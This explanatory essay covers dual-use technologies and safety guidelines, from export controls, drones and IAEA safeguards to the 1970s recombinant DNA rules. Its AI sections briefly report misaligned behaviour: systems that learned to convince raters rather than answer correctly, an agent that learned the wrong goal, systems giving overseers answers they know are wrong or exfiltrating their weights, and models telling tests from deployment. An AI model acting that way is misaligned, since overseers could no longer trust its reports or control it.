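# Dual-use technologies: how useful inventions are turned to harm, and what safety guidelines can do

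## What dual use means, and how misuse differs from misalignment

A dual-use technology can be used for harm as well as for the good its makers intended. Early examples came from chemistry. The Haber process, which makes ammonia on an industrial scale, was used to produce both modern fertiliser and munitions for the armies of the First World War. An essay in The Conversation notes that a common solvent occasionally used in cosmetics is also used to make mustard gas. Later examples come from nuclear physics, genetic engineering, software and artificial intelligence (AI). The usual response is to set rules, such as a code that scientists draw up for themselves, a condition that a funder attaches to a grant, or a law on exports. How well these rules work depends a good deal on where the harm comes from and on what the people who wrote them meant by "dual use".

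### Two senses of one term

Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, traces the term to export control, where it covered goods that manufacturers made for civilian customers but that had military uses too. The law still works this way. According to EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's 2021 regulation, dual-use items are those, software and technology included, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The American definition is a little wider. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), sets civil applications on one side, and on the other puts terrorism and weapons of mass destruction next to ordinary military use. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports.)

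Scientists and ethicists mostly use "dual use" to mean that a finding or a tool can do both good and harm. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council applied this sense to biology in an influential report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Rappert (2007) recounts in *The Dilemmas of Dual-use Research* that the committee defined its problem as the intentional use of biotechnology for destructive purposes, which applies whether the user is a soldier or a civilian.

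"Military" and "harmful" don't pick out the same things. The Conversation's essay gives the example of the internet, whose underlying technique was first meant to let military sites communicate in a nuclear war. In the other direction, it points to police forces that take up equipment meant for battlefields. Hähnel finds a weakness in both the legal and the moral sense of "dual use". The legal sense is precise, but it settles which items count without explaining what they have in common. The moral sense explains more, but it depends on people's intentions, so with enough ill will almost any household object qualifies, and a category that broad isn't much use to a customs officer.

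A small camera drone, bought to film weddings or inspect roofs, shows why the choice between senses of dual use matters. Under the civil and military sense, the question is what a foreign army would gain from the drone. In a rule that took effect on 13 August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the flight time at which its national-security controls begin from 30 minutes to 3 hours, and dropped a second criterion, how well the drone copes with gusts of wind. *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (Global Sanctions, 2026) reports that exporters can now send drones below the new threshold to most destinations without a licence, though controls on military buyers and military uses remain. A drone that can fly for two hours therefore no longer falls under the national-security controls, although the drone itself has not changed.

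When dual use means that a technology can be both beneficial and harmful, the important questions about a drone are whether it carries a camera, how hard it would hit somebody, and who is flying it. Its flight time hardly matters. European flight rules are based on these same questions. EASA's *Drone Operator Registration, Authorisations and Pilot Competency*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, tells operators to register in most cases if the drone has a camera that can capture personal data, weighs 250 grams or more, or can strike with more than 80 joules (roughly a one-kilogram drone at 45 km/h). Many drones must also broadcast the operator's registration number and the pilot's location in flight. These are aviation rules and are not called dual-use controls, but they are roughly what a regulator would write if it were worried about harm rather than military advantage.

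So one sense leads to an export licence for the company that ships the machine, and the other to a registration number for the person who flies it. The licence can stop a shipment to a foreign army but is no help against a neighbour who hovers over the garden, which is what registration is for. In practice lawmakers mix the two senses. The EU's export regulation, which mainly covers goods with military uses, also requires authorisation for surveillance software that buyers are likely to use for internal repression. For laboratories and AI companies, the wider sense, covering good and harmful ends, is usually the relevant one.

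### Four places harm can come from

The neighbour with the drone is a case of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a technology to cause harm. If the battery fails and the drone falls on a passer-by, or a careless pilot crashes it, that is an accident. Harm can also arise when many people adopt a technology and each behaves reasonably. If every household flies a drone, the noise and loss of privacy may be considerable even though no single flight is to blame.

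All three are possible with any machine. A fourth source requires a machine that pursues goals, and explaining it requires a few AI terms. A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Its *weights* are the numbers inside it that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. *Training* repeatedly adjusts those numbers, using large amounts of data, until the outputs improve. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools.

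Engineers set up a model's training and find out afterwards what behaviour it produced, rather than writing that behaviour line by line. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by over a hundred experts with guidance from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes two ways it can come about.

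In the first kind of misalignment, the developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers. The systems got better at convincing people that the answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. In the second kind, the reward is fine but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent could still get around the level competently, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference by watching it during training.

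Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguish misalignment from accidents by what the system knows. A system that makes a mistake does not know that its output will do harm, while a misaligned system causes harm knowingly, against the developer's intent. This distinction is hard to apply because it is hard to say what a program knows. Shah and colleagues acknowledge using a very expansive notion of knowing, which covers a learned "instinctive" bias and even a model that training has taught to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good. Under a strict reading, the coin-seeking agent would hardly qualify as misaligned. Drawing the line somewhere near there is still practical because the remedies differ, and Shah and colleagues chose their risk areas with remedies in mind.

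They also acknowledge that the areas overlap, as when a misaligned system gets help from a malicious person to copy its weights out of the company that built it. Bengio and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which someone deliberately designs or instructs an AI system to escape human control. The outcome might look the same as when a misaligned system escapes, but the cause would be misuse.

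The fourth category, harm from wide adoption, entered discussions of AI somewhat later than the others. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published by the AI policy research institute GovAI, argued that analysts had divided the dangers into misuse and accidents, which left out effects such as AI destabilising nuclear deterrence between states. Shah and colleagues call these structural risks, and define them as harms that changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would not have prevented.

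### The division in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues use three headings instead of four. *Malicious use* covers crime and fraud with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. *Malfunctions* covers two things, ordinary unreliability and what they call loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Systemic risks* covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and the two are easy to confuse.)

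Misalignment falls under malfunctions, in the part on loss of control, but it is not enough on its own to cause loss of control. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would also need the ability to undermine its overseers, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. A misaligned system that is weak, or that has no access to anything important, may be only a nuisance.

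| Source of harm | Does anyone mean harm? | Example | Heading in Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes, a person | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure | Malicious use |
| Accident | No | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance | Malfunctions (reliability) |
| Misalignment | No person does; the system's own goals lead there | A system gives its overseers confident answers that it knows to be wrong | Malfunctions (loss of control) |
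| Wide adoption | No | Reliance on AI tools weakens people's critical thinking | Systemic risks |

The first three examples come from Shah and colleagues and the last from Bengio and colleagues. Putting misalignment under "malfunctions" can mislead, because the word suggests a broken part. The coin-seeking agent had none, and it did very well what its training had taught it to do. Bengio and colleagues also say a system can be misaligned with its users, a community, or society as a whole, and not only with its designers' intentions. A system could therefore do precisely what its maker wanted and still count as misaligned.

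### Guidelines and whom they bind

A safety guideline is a written rule of conduct for people who build, supply or use a technology. A safeguard is a concrete measure that carries out a guideline, such as an identity check or a filter on what a chatbot will answer. Guidelines vary widely in who writes them, whom they bind, and what happens to people who ignore them.

The 2003 committee on biotechnology addressed researchers, and Rappert's list of its recommendations shows that it relied on several kinds of authority. It wanted scientists and journals to check publications for security risks voluntarily. It asked the government to extend the existing review of gene-splicing experiments at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to seven more classes of worrying experiment. It considered existing laws sufficient for guarding dangerous materials and supervising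 the staff who handle them.

Other guidelines bind suppliers. The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) summarises a 2019 EU regulation that limits the general public's access to substances that could be misused to make explosives, and provides for reports of suspicious transactions throughout the supply chain. EU export law also counts researchers as exporters if they send a controlled item electronically or carry it abroad in person. Anyone who applies for authorisation must tell the authorities who will use the item, where and for what, and must keep records for five years.

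AI companies often write the rules that apply to them. A frontier safety framework, for example, is a developer's own statement of which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. In February 2026, they wrote that most management of AI risk was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some of the practices legal requirements.

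Voluntary codes, funding conditions and laws differ greatly in force. Someone who breaks a voluntary code risks embarrassment, and a company that wrote its own code can rewrite it. A funding condition is stronger, because a laboratory that ignores it may lose its grant, but it applies only to those who took the money. A law binds everyone in the territory and carries penalties, but it stops at the border, so governments that want to control a trade have to act together. According to The Conversation's essay, 42 nations belong to the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical weapons. There is a separate dispute over whether the protection justifies the burden on research and industry.

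### Safety and security

In 2014, workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came into contact with anthrax because an incomplete laboratory procedure had left spores of the bacterium alive. In 2001, someone deliberately sent anthrax through the post. The 2014 incident was a failure of *safety*, which is protection against accidents, and the 2001 attack was a failure of *security*, which is protection against malice. The remedies have little in common. Better procedures and training would have helped in 2014. After the 2001 attack, as Rappert describes, the US Congress tightened the rules on registering, storing and transferring dangerous agents and on vetting the people who work with them.

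The terms are looser in AI. Bengio and colleagues use "safety" for protection against both malicious use and malfunctions, and "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of a model's source code. A microbiologist would use "security" for much of what an AI company calls safety work.

Malicious people adapt to defenses and look for whatever the defenders forgot, while accidents don't adapt, and this difference matters more than the vocabulary. Whether a valve is faulty doesn't depend on whether an inspector is present, so testing finds a lot of faults. Shah and colleagues accordingly expect standard safety engineering, including testing, to cope with most AI mistakes.

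A misaligned system fits neither description very well. It can be dangerous without any malicious person being involved, which makes it look like a safety problem. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Shah and colleagues therefore borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, like an employee who already has a key to the building.

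Safety guidelines are written for people. A pilot can lose a certificate, an exporter a licence and a laboratory its grant, and the rules work in large part because people want to avoid these losses. A misaligned system has no licence to lose and cannot be deterred by a fine, so such rules can affect it only through the people who train it, run it and decide what it may connect to. This leaves two questions, which may have different answers: what rules for people can do about malicious people, and what they can do about a system that is itself the source of the harm.

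## Why guidelines are proposed, and the objections to them

Ordinary law on negligence, fraud and assault covers most inventions well enough. People who want further rules for a dual-use technology usually argue that much of the harm would fall on outsiders, so makers take too little care. They add that a single actor could cause the harm, that it might be irreversible, and that a check at some stage would add little burden. The case for a guideline is weaker when fewer of these points hold.

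Uranium enrichment shows how a technology's harms can fall on outsiders. Enrichment raises the concentration of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need a higher concentration than natural uranium contains, and uranium enriched much further can be used in a bomb. In 2009 GE Hitachi asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. In a chapter of Harris (2016), *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, James Acton explains that the company would make large profits if lasers proved cheaper than the existing method. Electricity customers would hardly notice the savings, because enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5% of the cost of electricity. Everyone else bore the risk that other countries would develop laser enrichment and use it for weapons.

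The commission held that its only role in preventing the spread of weapons was to check how the company handled secrets. The White House, its departments and most of Congress ignored the matter. Of those who knew the process in detail, only GE Hitachi tried to assess the danger, reportedly in seven pages, three of which were author biographies. The commission granted the licence in September 2012. Acton criticises the government for never trying to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. He found that balance hard to judge himself, and he doesn't say the decision was wrong.

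The law can sometimes make whoever is able to prevent a harm pay for it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of American credit cards. Cardholders can challenge unauthorised charges above $50, so banks have a reason to invest in security. This works when a bank can afford the losses, but no company could pay for the damage from an epidemic, so the case for writing rules in advance is stronger for the largest harms.

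### How many attempts to expect

A rough sum shows why the spread of a technology worries people even if nearly everyone is decent:

attempts per year = people able × share of them willing in a given year

Suppose 10,000 people have the skill and equipment to do some great harm, and 1 in 100,000 of them is willing to try in any given year. That gives an average of 0.1 attempts a year, or one a decade. If cheaper equipment or a helpful tool raises the number of able people to a million, and the willing share stays the same, the average rises to 10 attempts a year.

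The reasoning behind the sum comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that in any large population a few people will do almost anything, however self-defeating, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or a wish to see what happens. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and that no threat of punishment would stop them. His estimate and the 1 in 100,000 above are both guesses.

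The sum counts attempts, and most attempts may fail. If one in a hundred succeeds, 10 attempts a year become one success a decade. Defences such as vaccines and software repairs limit the harm a successful attack can do. Deterrence lowers the willing share, since many people hold back if they expect the police to catch them, but it doesn't stop those who don't care about being caught. The two numbers in the sum also affect each other. Years of laboratory training probably weed out many impulsive people, so the newcomers would be more dangerous on average than the original 10,000. An attack that makes the news may also give others the idea.

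In this calculation, halving the share of people who are willing does as much good as halving the number who are able. Bostrom doubts that this holds for catastrophes. He estimates that if a technology made mass destruction easy, halving the number of willing people would lower the risk to civilisation by only 5 or 10%. Nobody can say beforehand whether a catastrophe would take one destructive user, a thousand, or a hundred thousand. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten, halving helps only where there were enough willing people before and too few afterwards. A halving is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, which is 5 to 10% of a range spanning three to six factors of ten. Screening people is therefore most useful early on, while only a few specialists can use the technology.

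### The unilateralist's curse

Harm can also come from people who all mean well. Suppose ten teams can each release the same finding or organism, and releasing it would do more harm than good. If each team thinks carefully but still has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With fifty teams, it is about 92%. In general, for *N* teams that each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

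Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named and modelled this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each actor in their model estimates the value of an action with some random error, as likely to be too low as too high, and acts if the estimate is positive. The group still acts too often, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts. If an action is harmful by as much as the typical error, the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead is about 50%. Auctions work the same way. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much in the opinion of every other bidder.

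The introduction of rabbits to Australia is a clear historical case of one person's decision causing widespread harm despite the restraint of others. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have brought wild rabbits to the country. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England because he thought a few "could do little harm" and would be nice to hunt. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

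The 40% figure assumes that the teams err independently. If they all rely on the same textbook, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance falls back towards 5%. Real research groups are somewhere between these two cases.

A guideline can help here even though nobody needs deterring. If the ten teams agree to release only when at least six of them favour it, the chance of a wrongful release drops below three in a million, again assuming independent errors. Bostrom and colleagues also show that even an arbitrary rule can help. If only the tallest person able to act may decide, the group no longer leans towards action, although the decision then depends on that one person's judgement. They cite a real joint decision from 1974, when American microbiologists paused gene-splicing experiments until they could discuss the dangers together.

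An obvious objection is that such deference would have silenced useful dissidents. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the judgement of most colleagues with the same access. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that the vote might include outsiders who would have backed him. They also concede that more conformity would make things worse in a group that is already too timid. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite side and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. That warning is fair, but it has less force for actions like Austin's, where a mistake is permanent and waiting a year would have meant missing some hunting.

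### Inventions that nobody can take back

Bostrom's 2019 paper considers permanence on a much larger scale, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could put it back, because inventions can't be un-invented. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, so Bostrom thinks the world was lucky.

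Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

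Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, the general remedies are drastic. He describes a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that computers monitor all day, and he calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He admits to saying almost nothing about the drawbacks, which is a large omission, since a government with that power could do terrible harm. The argument better supports his narrower proposals, such as background checks for staff in some types of biology laboratory.

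Another of his proposals concerns timing. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, it matters whether the protection arrives before the danger. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) apply this idea in *Differential technology development*, advising funders and regulators to delay or halt technologies that raise a risk, and to speed up those that defend against it, make the risky technology safer or replace it. They model this on climate policy, where governments advance low-emission technologies to replace dirtier ones. Sandbrink et al. (2024) published a later version as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

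The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. For example, earlier detection of disease outbreaks is useful whatever the source of the disease. But Bostrom acknowledges that getting a defence a few years sooner doesn't solve the problem where attack stays much easier than defence, as it arguably does with nuclear weapons.

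### The Misuse Chain

Guidelines can apply at different points on the way to harm. Anderljung and Hazell divide the process into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain: somebody gets hold of a capability and misuses it, the misuse does harm, and others respond. Their shorter account, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, applies the chain to sexual images faked with AI. The developer can stop its system from producing such images, a social media company can keep them from spreading, and a court can punish the person responsible.

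Measures at the first stage tend to be blunt. A developer that forbids a chatbot to write about violence also stops people from using it to discuss most war novels. At a later stage, when a picture is already on a website, the people who run the site can see what it is. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer measures at the later stages where these are good enough. They call the general problem the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*, meaning that nearly everything that prevents bad uses also prevents some good ones.

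One suggestion is to judge a safety measure by multiplying two ratios: the total harm of the misuses to the total value of the legitimate uses, and how much the measure reduces the misuses to how much it reduces the legitimate uses. Suppose a filter receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious, and blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the honest ones. It will stop 90 malicious requests and about 10,000 honest ones. The filter is worth having only if a malicious request does at least about 110 times as much harm as an honest request does good. That threshold is easy to meet for help with a weapon of mass destruction, but not for a rude poem.

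The case for restricting a capability is strongest when the harm is severe, the later stages offer little protection and the restriction can be precise. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions, since defence against them is poor and nobody wants to rely on retaliation. Fraudulent emails mostly don't qualify, because a filter can hardly distinguish a request for one from a request for a marketing letter, and the recipient's email provider has a better chance of catching the fraudulent email.

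### Objections to guidelines

Researchers often object that rules slow them down. Letourneur, Binder and Dupont, writing about research policy in France and elsewhere, add that some scientists will leave a heavily regulated field and take their expertise with them. They point out that anthrax research from the 1990s proved useful during the anthrax letter attacks of 2001. Official lists of dangerous work also lag behind the science. If the rules are as burdensome for trivial risks as for serious ones, people start to ignore them.

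These are good reasons to keep rules narrow, but Letourneur and colleagues still want oversight. They favour a committee of fellow scientists in each institution, which would review projects case by case and suggest safer alternatives. They concede that money and ambition can sway researchers. Separate committees are also subject to the unilateralist's curse. If fifty institutions each have a committee that decides independently, a project that 49 of them would refuse can go ahead at the fiftieth.

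Another objection is that secrecy hurts defenders. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software can help a thief exploit them, but it can also help the owner repair them. Anderljung and Hazell warn that if academics lose access to the most advanced AI models, society will understand those models less well. Secrecy is also hard to organise. Szilard tried to persuade fellow physicists not to publish on chain reactions. According to Bostrom, he would convince few of them without explaining why, but explaining would spread the idea.

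How far openness helps depends on what defenders can do with the information. The owner of a faulty program can fix it. When *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, hoping to weaken nuclear secrecy, its readers gained something to argue about but no protection from hydrogen bombs. There are also options between publishing and hiding. Shah and colleagues propose limiting dangerous AI capabilities to vetted users while using AI to strengthen society's defences. (With AI models that anyone can download, the dispute is sharper, because the developer can't take a release back.)

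Rules can also protect established companies. A large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales than a new one can. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine for it. Those firms would presumably welcome this because it would limit competition.

People have made the same complaint about nuclear rules for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 kept their special status, while the other members promised never to acquire one. In return, the treaty offered those members access to civil nuclear technology and a commitment to work towards disarmament. Acton quotes a 1969 memorandum to Henry Kissinger in which an American official called the disarmament clause "an essentially hortatory statement", meaning that it encouraged effort but required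 nothing in particular. Regulators can reduce this sort of unfairness by exempting small users or providing free compliance tools, but they can't remove it where a scheme depends on having few suppliers to watch.

Finally, the hazard may be smaller than the people writing the rules believe. If the share of able people willing to cause harm in the estimate of attempts is 1 in 10 million, a million able people would make one attempt a decade. Forecasts about dangerous technology have been wrong in both directions. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test to yield at most 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Given such large errors, a cheap check is easy to defend because a government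 can repeal it if the danger proves imaginary, but an expensive or intrusive measure needs much better evidence that the danger is real.

### Nuclear power and the rule-breaker

The first objection most people think of is that malicious people ignore guidelines. This is close to decisive against rules that bind only users, but many rules bind suppliers, who have businesses to protect and usually don't want to help a murderer. Export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals and their ingredients, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. A step that most users of a technology must pass through, such as buying from a supplier, is called a *chokepoint*. Regulating suppliers doesn't help when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's story.

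This reply has long been tested in civil nuclear power, where the possible cheats are governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the checking, through a system of monitoring and inspection known as "safeguards". The basic method is bookkeeping. Outside a reactor, the amount of each isotope stays practically constant, so the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal what leaves in the product and the waste. Inspectors check a country's declared stocks and what moves in and out, and a gap suggests that somebody has diverted material. Because measurements are never exact and inspectors can only sample, they can offer statistical confidence but not certainty.

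None of this physically stops a government. Acton repeats a common comparison to a burglar alarm rather than a door lock. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary likewise lists deterrence "through the risk of early detection" as an aim, and calls the size of that effect essentially impossible to quantify. The effect also depends on whether other countries will act on a detection.

The IAEA decides how often to inspect using a threshold called the *significant quantity*, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The official definition is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", with an allowance for losses in manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that it is commonly mistaken for the minimum needed for a bomb. Critics have long argued that even a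 beginner could build one with less, and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that figure, and it is already short of money. The threshold is therefore partly a budget decision, and Moore accepts that it arguably leaves a gap in the system.

India's nuclear test of May 1974 is the hardest case for the reply that guidelines can work through suppliers. The plutonium came from a research reactor called CIRUS, which Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and described the test as a peaceful explosion. The supply agreement dated from 1956, before the IAEA existed, and did not provide for international inspections. Respectable suppliers controlled the chokepoint, but the plutonium still ended up in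 a nuclear explosive because they had obtained only a promise. Afterwards the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter common conditions, including inspections.

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors there see only specified facilities and materials. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusion that everything under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan stayed in peaceful use. This can be true even of countries with nuclear weapons, because their weapons programmes are not inspected. Even in countries that had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, the agency had to strengthen its methods in the 1990s after undeclared material and activities were discovered.

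Keeping designs secret has worked less well. According to Acton, the enrichment plants in Iran, Pakistan and North Korea use technology acquired illicitly from Urenco, a European company. Yet Bostrom counted only nine nuclear-armed states in 2019, and no terrorist group is believed to have had a nuclear weapon. Inspections are not the only reason. An enrichment programme costs at least a few hundred million dollars, and during the Cold War both superpowers pressed their allies to give up the idea of a bomb.

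Still, the material makes the inspectors' job far easier than it would be in most fields. It is scarce and hard to make, so there are relatively few places to watch. It can be weighed and doesn't multiply, so weighing what is left can reveal a theft. With a bacterial culture or a computer file, a thief can take a copy and leave the original, and an inventory would find nothing missing.

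## Recombinant DNA and other things that copy themselves

A spilled chemical spreads out and gets weaker, but spilled bacteria can multiply. How far they get depends mainly on *R*, the average number of cells that each escaped cell leaves in the next generation. If *R* stays below 1, the population dies out. When *n* cells escape, the total number that ever live outside, including the first ones, averages

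*n* / (1 − *R*)

so 10,000 escaped bacteria with an *R* of 0.9 come to about 100,000 cells before the last one dies. If *R* is 1.1, the population grows 10,000-fold in about 97 generations. That is four days for a bacterium that divides every hour, and the growth continues until food runs short or something eats the bacteria.

Containment can lower either *n* or *R*. Cabinets, filters and air locks keep *n* small. An organism that can't live outside the laboratory has an *R* below 1, so a small leak dies out by itself. Biologists combined the two methods in the 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms.

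### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, combined DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that escaped bacteria might give people cancer, and Berg put off that step. By 1973 other groups could splice genes too, and scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Berg chaired the resulting committee.

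In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to devise guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Its members admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile work would have to wait.

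Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. Several things made that easier than it would be today. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders mostly knew each other. Some of the eleven signatories had invented the methods, so they were asking rivals to give up no more than they gave up themselves. The pause was also short, with a meeting already planned to discuss ending it. (And "everyone" can only mean the laboratories that anybody knew about.)

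### Matching containment to risk

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some thought the risks were imaginary. On the last evening, lawyers told the participants that an infected laboratory worker might sue, which apparently focused their attention. The participants agreed that most experiments should go ahead behind suitable barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles: scientists should plan containment as part of the experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment.

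| Estimated risk | When it applies | Main physical measures | Host organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small, as with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary strains |
| Low | The organism is new but unlikely to cause more disease or behave differently in nature | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing strains, and safer ones once available |
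| Moderate | The product might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filters, air pressure lower than outside | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested strains that grow only in the laboratory |

The last column is *biological containment*. The scientists would use weakened bacteria, and would carry the foreign DNA on a plasmid or virus that couldn't easily move to another host. (A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their own.) Berg and colleagues expected these barriers to work better than walls and cabinets, provided researchers tested them first. Bacteria are simpler to contain than some AI agents, which can plan an escape.

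Berg and colleagues still wanted scientists to defer some experiments. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture able to make a harmful product. They called the whole scheme provisional. Protection would be strictest at first, and scientists would revise the scheme as they learned more.

### The guidelines of 1976

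The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and weakened strains of *E. coli* from EK1 to EK3. More worrying experiments needed a higher combination of the two grades. At EK2, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds around a trillion bacteria, so a complete spill could still release 10,000 that were able to do so, which is why laboratories needed good safety cabinets as well.

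The microbiologist Roy Curtiss produced the first approved EK2 host and named it χ1776, for the bicentennial of American independence. It needs nutrients that it would rarely find outside a laboratory, and bile kills it, so it would struggle to survive in the gut. It was also so delicate that many researchers found it a nuisance to grow.

The guidelines were a condition of funding, so they did not bind companies without NIH grants. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, the city council halted the riskier experiments for several months in 1976 and asked a board of residents to study the question. In 1977 it made the NIH rules binding on everyone in the city, whether or not they had NIH funding.

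Even grant holders did not always comply. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the rat gene for insulin, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and began again. Nobody was hurt, and the episode mainly shows that ambition can tempt respectable scientists to skip a safety step.

The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978 because the evidence was reassuring. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, would not become an epidemic pathogen if it received foreign DNA. The strain had lived in laboratories for decades and had lost much of what it needed to settle in the gut. NIH scientists also tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened *E. coli* and giving the live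 bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. By the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt from the special rules.

It is hard to say how much credit the guidelines deserve. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, but if the danger was as small as the later tests suggest, there would probably have been none without the guidelines either. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. That seems too harsh, because nobody had done the tests when he signed, and the guidelines slowed research only modestly. Bacteria were making human insulin in the laboratory by 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. The people running the scheme also loosened it when the evidence changed, which doesn't happen with many rules.

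### What Asilomar left out

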